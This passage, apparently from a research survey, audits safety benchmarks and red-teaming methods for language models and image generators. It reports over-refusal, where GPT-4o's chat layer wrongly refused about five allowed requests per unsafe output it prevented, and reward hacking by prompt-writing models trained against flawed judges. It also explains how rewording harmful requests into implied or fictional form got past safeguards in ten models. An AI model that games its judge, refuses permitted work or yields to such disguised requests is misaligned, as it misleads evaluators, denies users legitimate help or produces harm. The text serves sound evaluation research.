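Two other tests grade the output itself. Lee and colleagues divide forbidden images into moderate and high risk, and tell the judge to choose the higher level when several apply. *VPA-Guard* rates the start image, the text, their combination and the finished video separately on scales from 1 to 5. For start images, level 2 covers material that approaches a policy's limits without clearly harmful intent. A tester can compare separate ratings like these to check whether a generator made a mild request worse or toned down a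 severe one.

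## How the wording of test requests changes the result: an audit of AdvBench and HarmBench

A model may refuse a harmful request that states its purpose openly but answer the same request when the purpose is only implied. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured this effect in AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of requests for language models. Many later sets derive from these two. For example, RedTeam-2K, the basis of JailBreakV-28K, includes some requests from AdvBench. Golchin and Wetter count more than 5,700 papers that cite the two sets or their main derivatives. Both work for Labelbox, which supplies people to label data and stands to gain if developers decide that existing test data are poor.

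### Who wrote the requests

AdvBench comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), a study of text strings that jailbreak language models. The researchers wrote 50 example requests and had an uncensored version of Vicuna, an open language model, generate more from them. The released file contains 520 requests.

Several members of the *HarmBench* (2024) team wrote its requests by hand, guided by GPT-4's summary of four AI companies' usage policies. HarmBench has 510 requests, but Golchin and Wetter tested only the 200 "standard" ones, which were modelled on AdvBench and one other set. Golchin and Wetter left out 100 requests for copyrighted text, 100 that come with background text and 110 that come with an image. In HarmBench's own tests, attacks succeeded considerably more often on the requests with background text. The audit therefore covers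 the part of HarmBench that most resembles AdvBench. Because people wrote HarmBench's requests, any fault the audit finds in both sets cannot be peculiar to model-written requests.

### Telltale wording

Golchin and Wetter listed the 40 most frequent words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases in the two sets combined. Many were openly incriminating, either because they name a crime or because they reveal the purpose in context, as "without getting caught" does. Golchin and Wetter argue that even unskilled wrongdoers rarely write like this, because such language sets off safety mechanisms. *Behind the Mask* (2025), which introduces a set of disguised requests, also describes AdvBench's requests as fairly direct. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses AdvBench as a source of direct harmful requests for testing prompt classifiers.

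The requests are clearly blunt, but Golchin and Wetter didn't compare them with requests from real wrongdoers. Chat logs provide some evidence that real requests are blunt too. *PurpCode* (2025), a study of how to make code-writing models safer, collected malicious requests from real conversations and describes their language as plain and goal-driven. *WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, found that many users' jailbreak prompts were exact copies of ones circulating online, so those users had not carefully crafted their attacks. Chat logs are a biased source, though, because researchers recognise malicious requests largely by their wording and would tend to miss well-disguised ones.

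Whether a language model wrote a text may also matter less than what its users asked it to write. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) had uncensored models rewrite harmful posts from the message board 4chan while keeping their meaning. On 184 pairs of original and rewritten posts, the tested models' results did not differ significantly. The comparison did not test which subjects a model would choose if it wrote from scratch.

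### Repetition

Golchin and Wetter also checked for repetition, a common fault of prompt writers. Like Bavalatti and colleagues, they represented each request's meaning as a list of numbers, and they compared every pair of lists a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. A request counts as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other request in the set reaches a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were duplicated. At 0.85, about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of a sample of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

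HarmBench had far less repetition than AdvBench. At the 0.85 threshold, 84% of its standard requests were unique, compared with 96.5% of 200 mathematics problems. HarmBench's smaller size explains little of the difference from AdvBench, because reducing the mathematics sample from 520 to 200 problems raised the unique share by less than three percentage points. The way the requests were written is a more likely cause, but comparing two sets cannot establish this.

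The figure of 11% probably exaggerates the problem. AdvBench's requests are short instructions that often begin with the same words, so two of them can score as similar while asking for different crimes. Mathematics problems, by contrast, usually describe different people and objects. But AdvBench also repeats content. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that 24 of its requests ask for bomb-making instructions. They also found faults in human-written sets, including a request for classified information about nuclear weapons, which a model is unlikely to know.

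For their tests on models, Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of near-duplicates at a threshold of 0.90. This left 207 of AdvBench's 520 requests and all 200 of HarmBench's. If the discarded requests added no information, the margin of error for a success rate measured on all 520 is about 1.6 times as wide as it would be for 520 independent requests.

### The test on ten models

GPT-5.1 reworded the requests to imply the harm without the telltale phrases and moved them into invented settings. The table gives the attack success rates (%) before and after one round of rewording.

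| Model | AdvBench, original | AdvBench, reworded | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.93 | 82.61 | 11.00 | 78.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.42 | 79.71 | 8.50 | 70.50 |
| Grok 4 | 17.87 | 90.82 | 36.00 | 80.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 81.18 | 0.50 | 89.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.14 | 91.79 | 14.00 | 80.50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.97 | 89.37 | 5.00 | 79.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.35 | 92.27 | 21.50 | 81.00 |
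| GLM 5.1 | 0.48 | 86.96 | 4.00 | 70.50 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.48 | 85.02 | 4.50 | 78.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.00 | 95.65 | 0.50 | 83.00 |
| Mean | 3.86 | 87.54 | 10.55 | 79.10 |

Success rose about as much on StrongREJECT, the set that Souly and colleagues built, from a mean of 3.54% to 88.06%. That set mixes requests written by hand, requests from language models and requests from earlier sets. Golchin and Wetter left out the 25 taken from AdvBench, so the effect extends beyond the two sets they audited. (A company blog post from February, Golchin (2026), in *The AI safety illusion*, gives slightly different averages, with about 5% and 14% for the original AdvBench and HarmBench requests.)

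The original scores also did not predict how the models ranked on the reworded requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash tied for the lowest success rate on the original AdvBench requests and had the highest on the reworded ones. GPT-4o did the same on HarmBench. Across the ten models, the correlation between the original and reworded HarmBench scores is almost zero (r = −0.03). Most of the reworded scores are close together, so chance affects their order, but the original scores would still have given a buyer almost no information about how a model responds to reworded requests.

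### Do the reworded requests ask for the same harm?

A request set in an invented world could produce an answer that is useless in the real one. Golchin and Wetter tried to exclude such cases by counting an attack as successful only if the answer served the original harmful purpose, was unsafe, and would work in practice with reasonable adjustments. GPT-5.1, which had reworded the requests, also made these judgements. It rated about 98% to 99% of the unsafe answers as practical on average, so the practicality test removed very few. It judged answers to the original requests for safety alone, under separate instructions, so the comparison is less direct than if the same scoring rule had applied to both sets.

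Three human experts checked 100 of the answers. GPT-5.1 agreed with their majority on safety in 90% of cases and on practicality in 94%. Pairs of experts agreed only 82% of the time on safety and 77% on practicality, which suggests that these judgments are difficult. High agreement is also easy to reach when nearly all answers fall into one class. If 88% of the checked answers were unsafe, as on the reworded AdvBench requests, a judge that called every answer unsafe would agree with the experts 88% of the time. Golchin and Wetter do not separate the 100 answers by original and reworded requests, and they report no separate human rating of whether the rewording preserved the requests' purpose.

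These weaknesses cast more doubt on the size of the increase than on whether it happened. Even if GPT-5.1 had wrongly counted an answer as harmful in a tenth of all the reworded AdvBench cases, the true rate would still be about 78%, compared with 3.86% for the originals.

Earlier results give some reason to doubt that almost every unsafe answer was practical. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks which get past a model's safety training tend to make its answers worse. They therefore score the quality of an answer as well as whether the model refused:

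score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 or 0, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. They compared automatic judges with human labels on 1,361 answers. On this scale, searching for refusal phrases overstated the attacks' success by 0.48 on average, while their own judge overstated it by 0.01. The attacks they tested included translation into little-used languages, which probably damages answers more than fluent English does. Golchin and Wetter's high practicality ratings may therefore be accurate, or GPT-5.1 may have scored the answers too high.

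People also disagree about what a model should refuse. HarmBench excludes "dual-intent" requests, which people could make for good or bad reasons, because developers would not want a model to refuse them. Moving a request into fiction can make it dual-intent, since a novelist or game designer might ask for the same thing. On this view, refusing some of the reworded requests would be over-refusal. The opposing argument is that detailed instructions are dangerous whoever asks for them. That argument is strong when the instructions would work in the real world, so its strength here depends on the practicality ratings. Testing harmless requests in the same fictional style would have shown whether the models could tell them from harmful ones.

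### What a low score on the original sets means

A low attack success rate on AdvBench shows that a model refuses blunt requests for harmful things. That is a useful minimum, because some people do ask bluntly. Grok 4's 36% attack success rate on the original HarmBench requests is therefore a bad result. But a low rate does not show that a model would also refuse requests that have the same purpose but are worded less bluntly.

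Golchin and Wetter conclude that telltale phrases, more than malicious intent, drive the refusals. Their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the phrases, because the rewording also changed the setting. Fictional settings were already a well-known way to jailbreak models, and might have worked with the incriminating phrases left in. Testing each change separately would show how much each one matters. Golchin and Wetter also suggest that developers' private tests rely on similar phrases, but their evidence is indirect. The developers had reported that these models were reasonably safe, and the models then failed on the reworded requests.

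### Why a harmless sentence can produce a harmful picture

The wording of a request to an image generator affects both whether filters block it and what the generator draws. A sentence leaves out most of what a picture has to show, such as clothing, faces and surroundings, so the generator fills in these details from patterns in its training data. It can therefore add something harmful that the request did not mention.

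*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes the best collection of such cases, which comes from a public contest in 2023. Participants typed requests that sounded harmless, saw up to 12 pictures from DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, and submitted any harmful picture with its prompt. Five trained raters checked each submission, and participants earned points when the raters called the prompt safe and the picture unsafe. The first round produced 1,518 submissions from 88 people, who reported using no particular attack for half of them.

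Several mechanisms appear in the submissions:

- A harmless object or substance can look like a harmful one, and the picture carries no label to tell them apart.
- Generators often ignore words such as "not" and "without", so they draw the very thing the prompt excludes.
- A vague phrase leaves the generator to fill in who is present, and it may choose a stereotype.
- Some words have strong associations in the training data. Artists' names and terms for digital art were among the words most closely linked to sexually explicit pictures, though a text filter has no reason to block them.
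- A phrase may have a second meaning in a particular culture that a filter doesn't recognise.

For 657 submissions, both the raters and a group of text classifiers labeled the prompt safe, but raters judged 64.1% of the pictures unsafe. Participants tried roughly ten different prompts for each one they submitted, and they chose pictures they considered harmful, so 64.1% is not the rate at which safe prompts produce unsafe pictures.

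Harmless prompts in general produce unsafe output much less often. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image model on collections with different shares of unsafe pictures, from none to 9.6%. On safe prompts, about 1% of the output was unsafe regardless of the training data. On the full test, where nine in ten prompts were adversarial, the unsafe share rose from 16.6% with no unsafe training pictures to 26.4% with the largest share of them. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the 16.6% comes partly from the model combining elements it learned separately, which would explain how it can draw a harmful scene without having seen one.

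The bluntness of a prompt therefore does not reliably predict what an unfiltered image generator will draw, as results with I2P's mildly worded prompts had already suggested. Golchin and Wetter's result applies more directly to the chat model and input filter that process requests in a deployed system. A reworded request that gets past them must still make the generator produce the intended image. Potter and colleagues found that disguising the intent of a request reduced harmful output from open video models, whereas the language models Golchin and Wetter tested usually understood and answered the disguised requests.

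### Prompts by people and prompts by models

When they aren't asked for harmful content, language models write tamer image prompts than people do. *PromptMap* (2025), which describes a tool for exploring image prompts, used a model to generate 12.3 million everyday prompts. A detector for sexual and otherwise unsafe content flagged 5.38% of them, compared with 43.57% of the prompts in DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts. The gap suggests that a tester who asks a model for realistic prompts without specifying the harms will get too few of the risky ones that people type, although neither set consists of test requests.

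In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) compared requests meant to cause harm written by people and by language models. They took 1,000 prompts from the Nibbler contest and had four language models write variants, guided by a human prompt, a description of a strategy participants had used, or both. Using both gave 27,650 new prompts. Three image classifiers scored the resulting pictures. The table shows the percentage each classifier flagged and the number of different places named in the prompts.

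| Who wrote the prompts | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion's filter | Q16 | Places named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.1 | 15.4 | 18.4 | 58 |
| Models, given a human prompt | 40.0 | 3.0 | 16.7 | 186 |
| Models, given a strategy | 51.4 | 1.5 | 12.5 | 130 |
| Models, given both | 30.8 | 36.3 | 11.7 | 535 |

The models clearly added geographical variety. Some of the increase to 535 places comes from having 28 times as many prompts, but the 1,050 prompts written from a strategy alone named more than twice as many places as the 1,000 human ones. One of the seven strategies was to vary the location, so the models were partly following instructions. The strategy-only group was limited to 1,050 prompts because the models refused more often without a human prompt to work from.

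The success rates do not show which writer is better. Prompts written from a strategy alone had the highest rate according to NudeNet, which looks for exposed body parts, and the lowest according to Stable Diffusion's filter. Quaye and colleagues take this to mean that such prompts concentrate on sexual content. However, Stable Diffusion's filter also targets sexual content, so its rate should have been high too.

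The comparison also favours the human prompts, because their pictures were the ones participants had submitted as harmful, while five generators each made one new picture for every model-written prompt. Even among the submitted pictures, no classifier flagged more than 41.1%.

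## Success rates that fell when people checked the images: the RISE audit

The three classifiers that Quaye and colleagues used disagreed widely about the same pictures. Such disagreement matters even more when a classifier's outputs also determine which prompts a language model writes next. Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) examined several methods that work this way in *RISE*. They compared the usual judges with human labels, scored the methods' pictures again with a better judge, and then ran their own attack. White Circle, which sells AI security, published the paper in September 2026.

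### Prompt writers that learn from feedback

In each of these methods, a language model writes a prompt, the generator draws a picture, a judge or a second model assesses it, and the assessment affects the next prompt. Gopher learned this way in the fourth method of the DeepMind study. The methods differ mainly in what they reward.

Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *FLIRT*, left the language model itself unchanged and updated the few example prompts that it imitates. In the most effective version, a new prompt replaces an old example if this raises the list's total score:

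score = λ₁ × effectiveness + λ₂ × second objective

Effectiveness is the sum of the probabilities given by two classifiers, NudeNet, which detects nudity, and Q16, which detects offensive or disturbing content more broadly. The optional second objective rewards either variety or harmless-sounding wording. When effectiveness was the only objective, 85.2% of the prompts made Stable Diffusion produce a flagged picture, but only 57.1% of the prompts were unique. Against a version with medium safety settings, the success rate rose to 90.8% and the unique share fell to 30.8%, similar to how Gopher's prompts had become repetitive, focusing on invisibility. Amazon later adapted FLIRT to test its own models for both harmful output and over-refusal, according to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025).

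*ART* (2024) searches for harmless prompts that produce harmful pictures. One model suggests changes based on each picture, and another rewrites the prompt. A prompt succeeds if all four text detectors classify it as safe and at least one of six image detectors flags at least one of five pictures made from it. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 56.25% of the prompts succeeded. Ordinary photo captions succeeded 6.27% of the time, which suggests how often the detectors raise false alarms.

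Cao, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling*, introduced RPG-RT, which retrains its language model after every round. It prefers prompts whose pictures the judge flags to prompts that the system refuses or answers with a safe picture. Among prompts with flagged pictures, and likewise among prompts with safe ones, it prefers the higher

score = harmfulness + 2 × similarity to what an unprotected model draws from the original prompt

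A refusal ranks at least as high as a safe picture, because it suggests that the prompt came close to producing something forbidden. The paper uses NudeNet to judge nudity. For "discrimination", it counts a picture as unsafe if it shows a face with darker skin, so its success rates in that category do not measure discrimination.

FGPI (Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a prompt writer on feedback about earlier attempts. *DREAM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) aims for a population of prompts that is both effective and varied, instead of improving one prompt at a time.

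### How well the usual judges matched human labels

Kharlapenko and colleagues labelled about 1,300 pictures as showing no or a weak violation, a borderline case, or an explicit violation. They counted only the last group as violations. Two measures then describe a judge:

precision = violations it flags / all pictures it flags

recall = violations it flags / all violations

A judge with low precision raises many false alarms, and one with low recall misses many violations. The table shows precision, then recall, for female nudity, which the researchers used to compare methods because all the systems they tested forbid it. InternVL2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are general models that read images. The researchers gave Gemini written criteria that they had refined in pilot runs.

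| Generator | Pictures | Violations | NudeNet | InternVL2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 189 | 53 | 0.67 / 0.08 | 0.35 / 0.79 | 0.67 / 0.70 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 164 | 26 | 0.60 / 0.12 | 0.19 / 0.88 | 0.51 / 0.73 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 64 | 21 | 0.71 / 0.24 | 0.33 / 0.95 | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 87 | 22 | 0.17 / 0.05 | 0.29 / 0.95 | 0.56 / 0.91 |
| Leonardo.ai | 258 | 137 | 0.88 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.83 | 0.87 / 0.76 |

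In the first four rows, NudeNet found between 5% and 24% of each system's violations, which works out to 13 of 122 overall. InternVL2 found most of the violations, but largely because it flagged most pictures. A judge that flagged every picture would have a precision equal to the share of violations in the sample. For GPT-Image-2, that share and InternVL2's precision were both 0.33, and InternVL2 must have flagged about 60 of the 64 pictures. For the other three systems, its precision was only three to seven percentage points higher than the share of violations.

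NudeNet did much better on Leonardo.ai, whose defences were the easiest to get past. This may be because a strict output filter removes the most obvious nudity and leaves the violations a detector is likely to miss. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested a nudity detector on three collections of ordinary and generated images. The detector also missed far more than it wrongly flagged, but its miss rates of 12% to 25% were much lower than NudeNet's on the filtered systems.

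NudeNet can also overcount. *TEA* (2026) reports that it flagged 67.9% of one set of pictures from FLUX.1-dev, while LlavaGuard, a safety model that does not treat bare skin alone as a violation, flagged 11.5%. GPT-4o, the judge in T2VSafetyBench, also erred in both directions. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) scored ART's attacks on another FLUX model with three automatic judges and got success rates of 43.8%, 31.4% and 0.8%. The figures in the two 2026 papers don't show which judge was right, but they support the audit's main complaint with evidence from outside White Circle.

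Kharlapenko and colleagues calibrated Gemini against their labels and set a threshold of 0.7 for counting a picture as a violation. On a slightly different sample of DALL·E 3 pictures, this gave a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.77. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removed every false alarm but reduced recall to 0.09. Some models were hardly usable as judges at any threshold because they often refused to judge the images; GPT-4.1 refused 242 of 582 sexual images.

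The comparison somewhat favours Gemini, because the researchers chose most of the nudity pictures by Gemini's own scores. They took extra pictures from the top range, which makes Gemini's recall look higher than it would be on a random sample. They apparently took none scoring between 0.6 and 0.7, just below the threshold, where a judge is most likely to be wrong.

The labels are also uncertain. Members of the research team assigned them without detailed guidelines. Agreement on nudity ranged from 0.46 to 0.57 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. For hate, violence, self-injury and suicide, it was between 0.24 and 0.38. Counting borderline pictures as harmless also penalises judges designed to apply a broader definition of unsafe. Mehrabi and colleagues, for instance, define an unsafe image as one that might offend, threaten or cause anxiety,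 so some of what the audit calls Q16's false alarms would be correct by that definition.

One result suggests that the audit did not run every judge the way its designers did. A sexual-content detector from *ART* flagged almost every picture in all the samples, including the hate and suicide pictures. In *ART*'s own tests, the second of its two sexual-content detectors flagged none of the 1,240 pictures made from ordinary captions. The two tests used very different pictures, but a different threshold could also explain part of the gap.

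### Scoring the same pictures again

Kharlapenko and colleagues next ran three of the learning methods with judges like those in the original papers, then had Gemini score the same pictures. People did not check this comparison.

RPG-RT was tested on DALL·E 3 with 33 prompts and 30 images per prompt. NudeNet classified 17 of the 33 prompts (52%) as successful. Gemini classified only 3 of the 990 images as successful, so at most 3 prompts (9%) succeeded by that measure. Gemini had missed about 30% of the violations in the DALL·E 3 sample, far too few to explain the difference.

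FGPI's successes fell from 55 of 75 prompts to 5 on a local system that combined FLUX.2 with OpenAI's moderation classifier. Gemini classified 2.9% of the trained writer's pictures as violations, compared with 2.5% of the untrained writer's. The training therefore produced a high score from its own judge but almost no increase in violations. The success rate of Curiosity, an older reinforcement learning method, fell from 100% to 0% on the same system.

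These results do not prove that the published success rates were wrong. Cao and colleagues reported a 31.33% success rate for RPG-RT on DALL·E 3, which is 94 of 300 pictures made from ten selected prompts. The auditors did not relabel those pictures. They attacked DALL·E 3 as it was at the time of their test, and they used 33 other prompts because the original ten were not public. The auditors' run of RPG-RT is probably close to the original, since it reached 75% on a local model for which the published figure is 77%.

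The evidence about FGPI is weaker. Kharlapenko and colleagues had no code or training data for it, so they rebuilt it from the description. They also did not run it on DALL·E 3, where Xu and colleagues had reported a success rate of 85.71%. They describe all their reproductions as best-effort and did not match every original training budget. The audit does not cover some related methods, such as *GenBreak* (2025).

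Better judging would not have changed the results for SneakyPrompt and two other rewording methods, PGJ and MACPrompt. The auditors' versions succeeded 92% to 100% of the time on local models, within four percentage points of the published rates. On DALL·E 3, all three scored zero, both by the methods' own judges and by human review.

### What training does to a judge's errors

A judge's errors also distort the success rate on a fixed test set such as the AILuminate benchmark, but the distortion is limited because the prompts stay the same. A model being trained to write prompts can raise the measured rate by causing either more violations or more false alarms, and false alarms are usually easier to cause on a well-defended system.

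Suppose a judge recognises every violation but wrongly flags 40% of beach photographs. Prompts for forbidden pictures get past the filters 2% of the time, and prompts for beach photographs always do. A writer that divides its prompts equally between the two has a measured success rate of 21% and a true rate of 1%. The judge rewards beach prompts far more often, so training moves the writer towards them. If it eventually writes only beach prompts, the measured rate is 40% and the true rate is zero. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen without any intention to deceive.

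Low recall also misdirects training. NudeNet missed more than nine in ten violations on DALL·E 3, so a prompt-writing model trained on its labels would usually get no reward for a prompt that produced a violation.

The RPG-RT results fit this account. In the labelled DALL·E 3 sample, two thirds of the pictures that NudeNet flagged were violations. In the RPG-RT run, NudeNet must have flagged at least 17 pictures, one for each successful prompt, and Gemini accepted at most three of them. A judge's precision on one sample may therefore be a poor predictor of its precision on pictures from a writer trained against it.

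Mehrabi and colleagues had tested the effect of classifier errors, but only random ones. They reversed 5%, 10% or 20% of the verdicts on Stable Diffusion's pictures, and the most effective version of FLIRT still reached a 77.6% success rate with 20% reversed. A writer cannot learn to cause random errors, because they do not favour any particular kind of prompt, but it can learn to cause the false alarms in the beach example, which recur whenever it uses the same kind of prompt.

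Kharlapenko and colleagues got more violations when they used scores from Gemini, a better judge, as the training reward. The share of pictures with violations rose from 0% to 13.0% for Curiosity, from 2.9% to 8.3% for FGPI, and from 0.3% to 1.7% for RPG-RT. Gemini also did the final scoring, so these gains may include false alarms that the prompt writers had learned to cause. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), a study of how to remove nudity from image models, avoids this problem in its main experiment by using NudeNet to guide training and a different detector to measure the result.

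### Stricter filters and older prompts

The local system let Kharlapenko and colleagues change the filter while keeping the generator the same. The filter blocked any picture whose sexual-content score exceeded a threshold, which they set at 0.85 for a lenient filter and 0.05 for a strict one. The table gives the share of pictures that Gemini classified as violations.

| Prompt writer | Trained and tested on lenient filter | Trained on lenient, tested on strict | Trained and tested on strict filter |
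|---|---|---|---|
| FGPI, original kind of reward | 2.9% | 0% | 0% |
| FGPI, Gemini as reward | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Curiosity, Gemini as reward | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |

Each FGPI figure comes from about 375 pictures, so a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8%. Training directly against the strict filter did not help, because the researchers got only 3 violations from 1,550 attempts when collecting training examples for FGPI with that filter, compared with 51 from 1,444 with the lenient one.

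RPG-RT's original results also show that transfer depends on the defence. Cao and colleagues trained one writer against Stable Diffusion 2, which has some safety training, and it succeeded there 97.3% of the time. Against an older Stable Diffusion with an image filter, it succeeded 6.5% of the time, while a writer trained against that filter reached 43.2%. The filter-trained writer transferred better, succeeding 51.5% of the time on Stable Diffusion 2. Combining the image filter with a method that steers pictures away from harmful content lowered the success rate to 34.2% for a writer trained against both, and adding a text classifier lowered it to 13.9%.

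Mehrabi and colleagues reported much stronger transfer. Between 54.7% and 93.8% of the prompts that succeeded on ordinary Stable Diffusion also worked on four safer versions. But all five systems were variants of one model, and the same two classifiers scored the results, so any false alarms on one variant could recur on the others.

Developers can also update their systems after prompts are released, which may make the prompts less effective. Kharlapenko and colleagues took 2,048 prompts from DREAM's public collection, half written against a text filter and half against an image filter, both on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Gemini judged 0.8% of them successful on DALL·E 3 and none on GPT-Image-2. The prompts were not written for either system, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of their age from the effect of changing the target. Either way, such a collection can stop revealing a system's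 faults long before developers have fixed them.

RPG-RT also depended heavily on the human-written prompts it started from. Its successful prompts mostly repeated or recombined pieces of them, and it had no successes when the auditors gave it simpler starting prompts. If a company learns to block the original prompts, a method that only rearranges them would have few other prompts to produce.

### New attacks on the same systems

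In RISE's own search, a language model develops general instructions for writing prompts, keeps the instructions that score best, and uses them to write many new prompts. Kharlapenko and colleagues generated three images from each prompt and, much as in T2I-RiskyPrompt, counted the prompt as successful if any of the three was a violation. The table shows the final stage of the nudity search, run on GPT-Image-2 with its default filter setting.

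| Generator | Successful according to Gemini | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.1% | 3.3% |

The confirmed rates show that near-zero results for earlier prompts did not mean the systems were safe. A developer who tested GPT-Image-2 only with the DREAM prompts would have found no violations, although a new search could still produce them. The released prompts test resistance only to certain known attacks, so a new search is needed to test whether an attacker can find others.

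Ordinary users would see violations at much lower rates, because the search had already used up to 2,500 pictures on each system to develop its instructions, and the language model's safety training had been removed. The final stage used 1,500 pictures, so each percentage comes from at most 500 prompts. GPT-Image-2's 3.3% represents about 16 prompts, with a margin of error of at least 1.6 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger, because all the prompts came from about five sets of instructions.

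People rejected almost half of the DALL·E 3 prompts that Gemini had counted as successful, although Gemini's precision of 0.67 in the labelled sample implied that they would reject about a third. This may be because the search had been optimising for Gemini's score, as RPG-RT had for NudeNet's.

White Circle has a commercial interest in showing that image generators are vulnerable, and the paper's own method looks better if earlier methods look weak. The researchers withhold their instructions and attack prompts to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot check the confirmed rates directly. They plan to release the code, the local test system and some of the judging criteria, which would let others repeat the comparison of methods on that system.

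For other kinds of harm, Gemini flagged too many prompts for the team to review them all. In most cases they multiplied the success rate based on Gemini's flags by Gemini's precision on a labelled sample. For graphic violence on Nano Banana 2, for example, 54.9% × 0.38 gives 20.9%. The adjusted rates for GPT-Image-2 were 7.4% for suicide, 11.2% for self-injury, 19.1% for graphic violence and 31.0% for hateful images, all higher than its rate for nudity. The figure for hateful images relies on one person's labels for 30 flagged pictures, and from sampling error alone it could be anywhere from about 22% to 40%.

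## How OpenAI tests its own image and video generators

When Kharlapenko and colleagues attacked GPT-Image-2, they saw only the pictures that its filters let through. OpenAI can also examine the pictures that the filters block, and it reports such tests in its system cards. Many of the published scores are above 95%, but similar percentages can measure different things because OpenAI changed the prompts, the layers it tested and the counting method from one card to the next.

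| Release | Test prompts | What OpenAI measured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o image generation, March 2025 | Outside testers' conversations, synthetic conversations, real-world scenarios | Unsafe outputs and wrongful refusals, with and without the chat model's refusals |
| Sora 2, September 2025 | Prompts from red teaming | How well the output filters sorted finished videos |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, April 2026 | Hard prompts designed for the test | Unsafe images that each filter caught |
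| ChatGPT Images 2.5, September 2026 | Hard prompts designed for the test | Safe images, blocked requests and unsafe images shown |

### GPT-4o: the price of an extra layer

OpenAI tested GPT-4o's image generation with prompts from three sources. First, outside testers recruited from OpenAI's own network and the data company Scale AI tried to get forbidden pictures and were free to use jailbreaks. OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test it could rerun. Second, OpenAI generated thousands of synthetic conversations from its written policy, presumably with a language model. Some of these conversations included uploaded images. Third, it used text requests meant to reflect real-world use.

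OpenAI ran each set of prompts twice, once with only the prompt and output filters on, and once with the chat model also able to refuse. On the outside testers' prompts, the filters alone scored 0.955 for avoiding unsafe output and 0.941 for not refusing allowed requests. Adding the chat model's refusals raised the first score to 0.971 and lowered the second to 0.856. The table converts the scores for all three sets into counts per 1,000 requests.

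| Source of prompts | Unsafe outputs, filters only | Unsafe outputs, with chat model | Wrongful refusals, filters only | Wrongful refusals, with chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 45 | 29 | 59 | 144 |
| Synthetic conversations | 31 | 25 | 101 | 170 |
| Real-world scenarios | 71 | 68 | 4 | 7 |

On the outside testers' prompts, the chat model prevented 16 unsafe outputs and wrongly refused 85 more requests, about five for each unsafe output prevented. On the synthetic conversations, the ratio was more than eleven to one. These ratios assume that both scores are shares of the same number of requests, but OpenAI does not state how many of the test requests its policy allowed, so the true ratios may differ. Whether the extra refusals are acceptable also depends on the harm prevented, since stopping one piece of extremist propaganda may justify refusing several harmless posters.

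The chat model prevented more unsafe outputs for violent, abusive and hateful pictures than for any other kind, and it also added the most wrongful refusals there. The next table gives counts per 1,000 before and after adding the chat model.

| Category and source | Test examples | Unsafe outputs | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent, abusive or hateful, outside testers | 1,266 | 86 → 48 | 83 → 205 |
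| Violent, abusive or hateful, synthetic | 1,627 | 41 → 32 | 111 → 179 |
| Erotic, outside testers | 364 | 29 → 21 | 88 → 116 |
| Erotic, synthetic | 927 | 10 → 8 | 125 → 141 |
| Illicit instructions, outside testers | 25 | 1 → 1 | 41 → 41 |
| Illicit instructions, synthetic | 309 | 28 → 23 | 26 → 52 |

OpenAI's policy generally allowed violence in artistic or fictional settings, and hateful symbols in educational ones. A system applying the policy has to judge the context as well as the subject, which OpenAI acknowledges is difficult. The chat model may have been more cautious than the image policy required.

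The scores of 0.999 and 0.959 for illicit instructions from outside testers cannot be simple fractions of 25 examples, because each example would change the score by 0.04. OpenAI may have averaged repeated runs, but it does not explain the calculation.

Synthetic conversations can cover parts of the policy that human testers neglect. The outside testers supplied only 25 examples of illicit instructions, while the generated set had 309. OpenAI takes the similar overall results from both sources as further evidence that its policies work consistently. That inference is reasonable for its written rules, but conversations generated from a policy are unlikely to reveal a harm that its writers did not foresee. In the two largest categories, the synthetic conversations also produced fewer unsafe outputs than the human testers' prompts did.

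The real-world set had the highest rate of unsafe output, which is odd because its prompts were not written as attacks. OpenAI drew them from across its safety categories and aimed to represent production use. A sample drawn this way would contain far more sensitive requests than ordinary use does, so the rate of about 7% is probably higher than the share of unsafe pictures among all those people made. Wrongful refusals rose only from 4 to 7 per 1,000, so the chat model's caution apparently added far fewer of them on everyday requests than on the testers' prompts.

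### Sora 2: filters without a trained model

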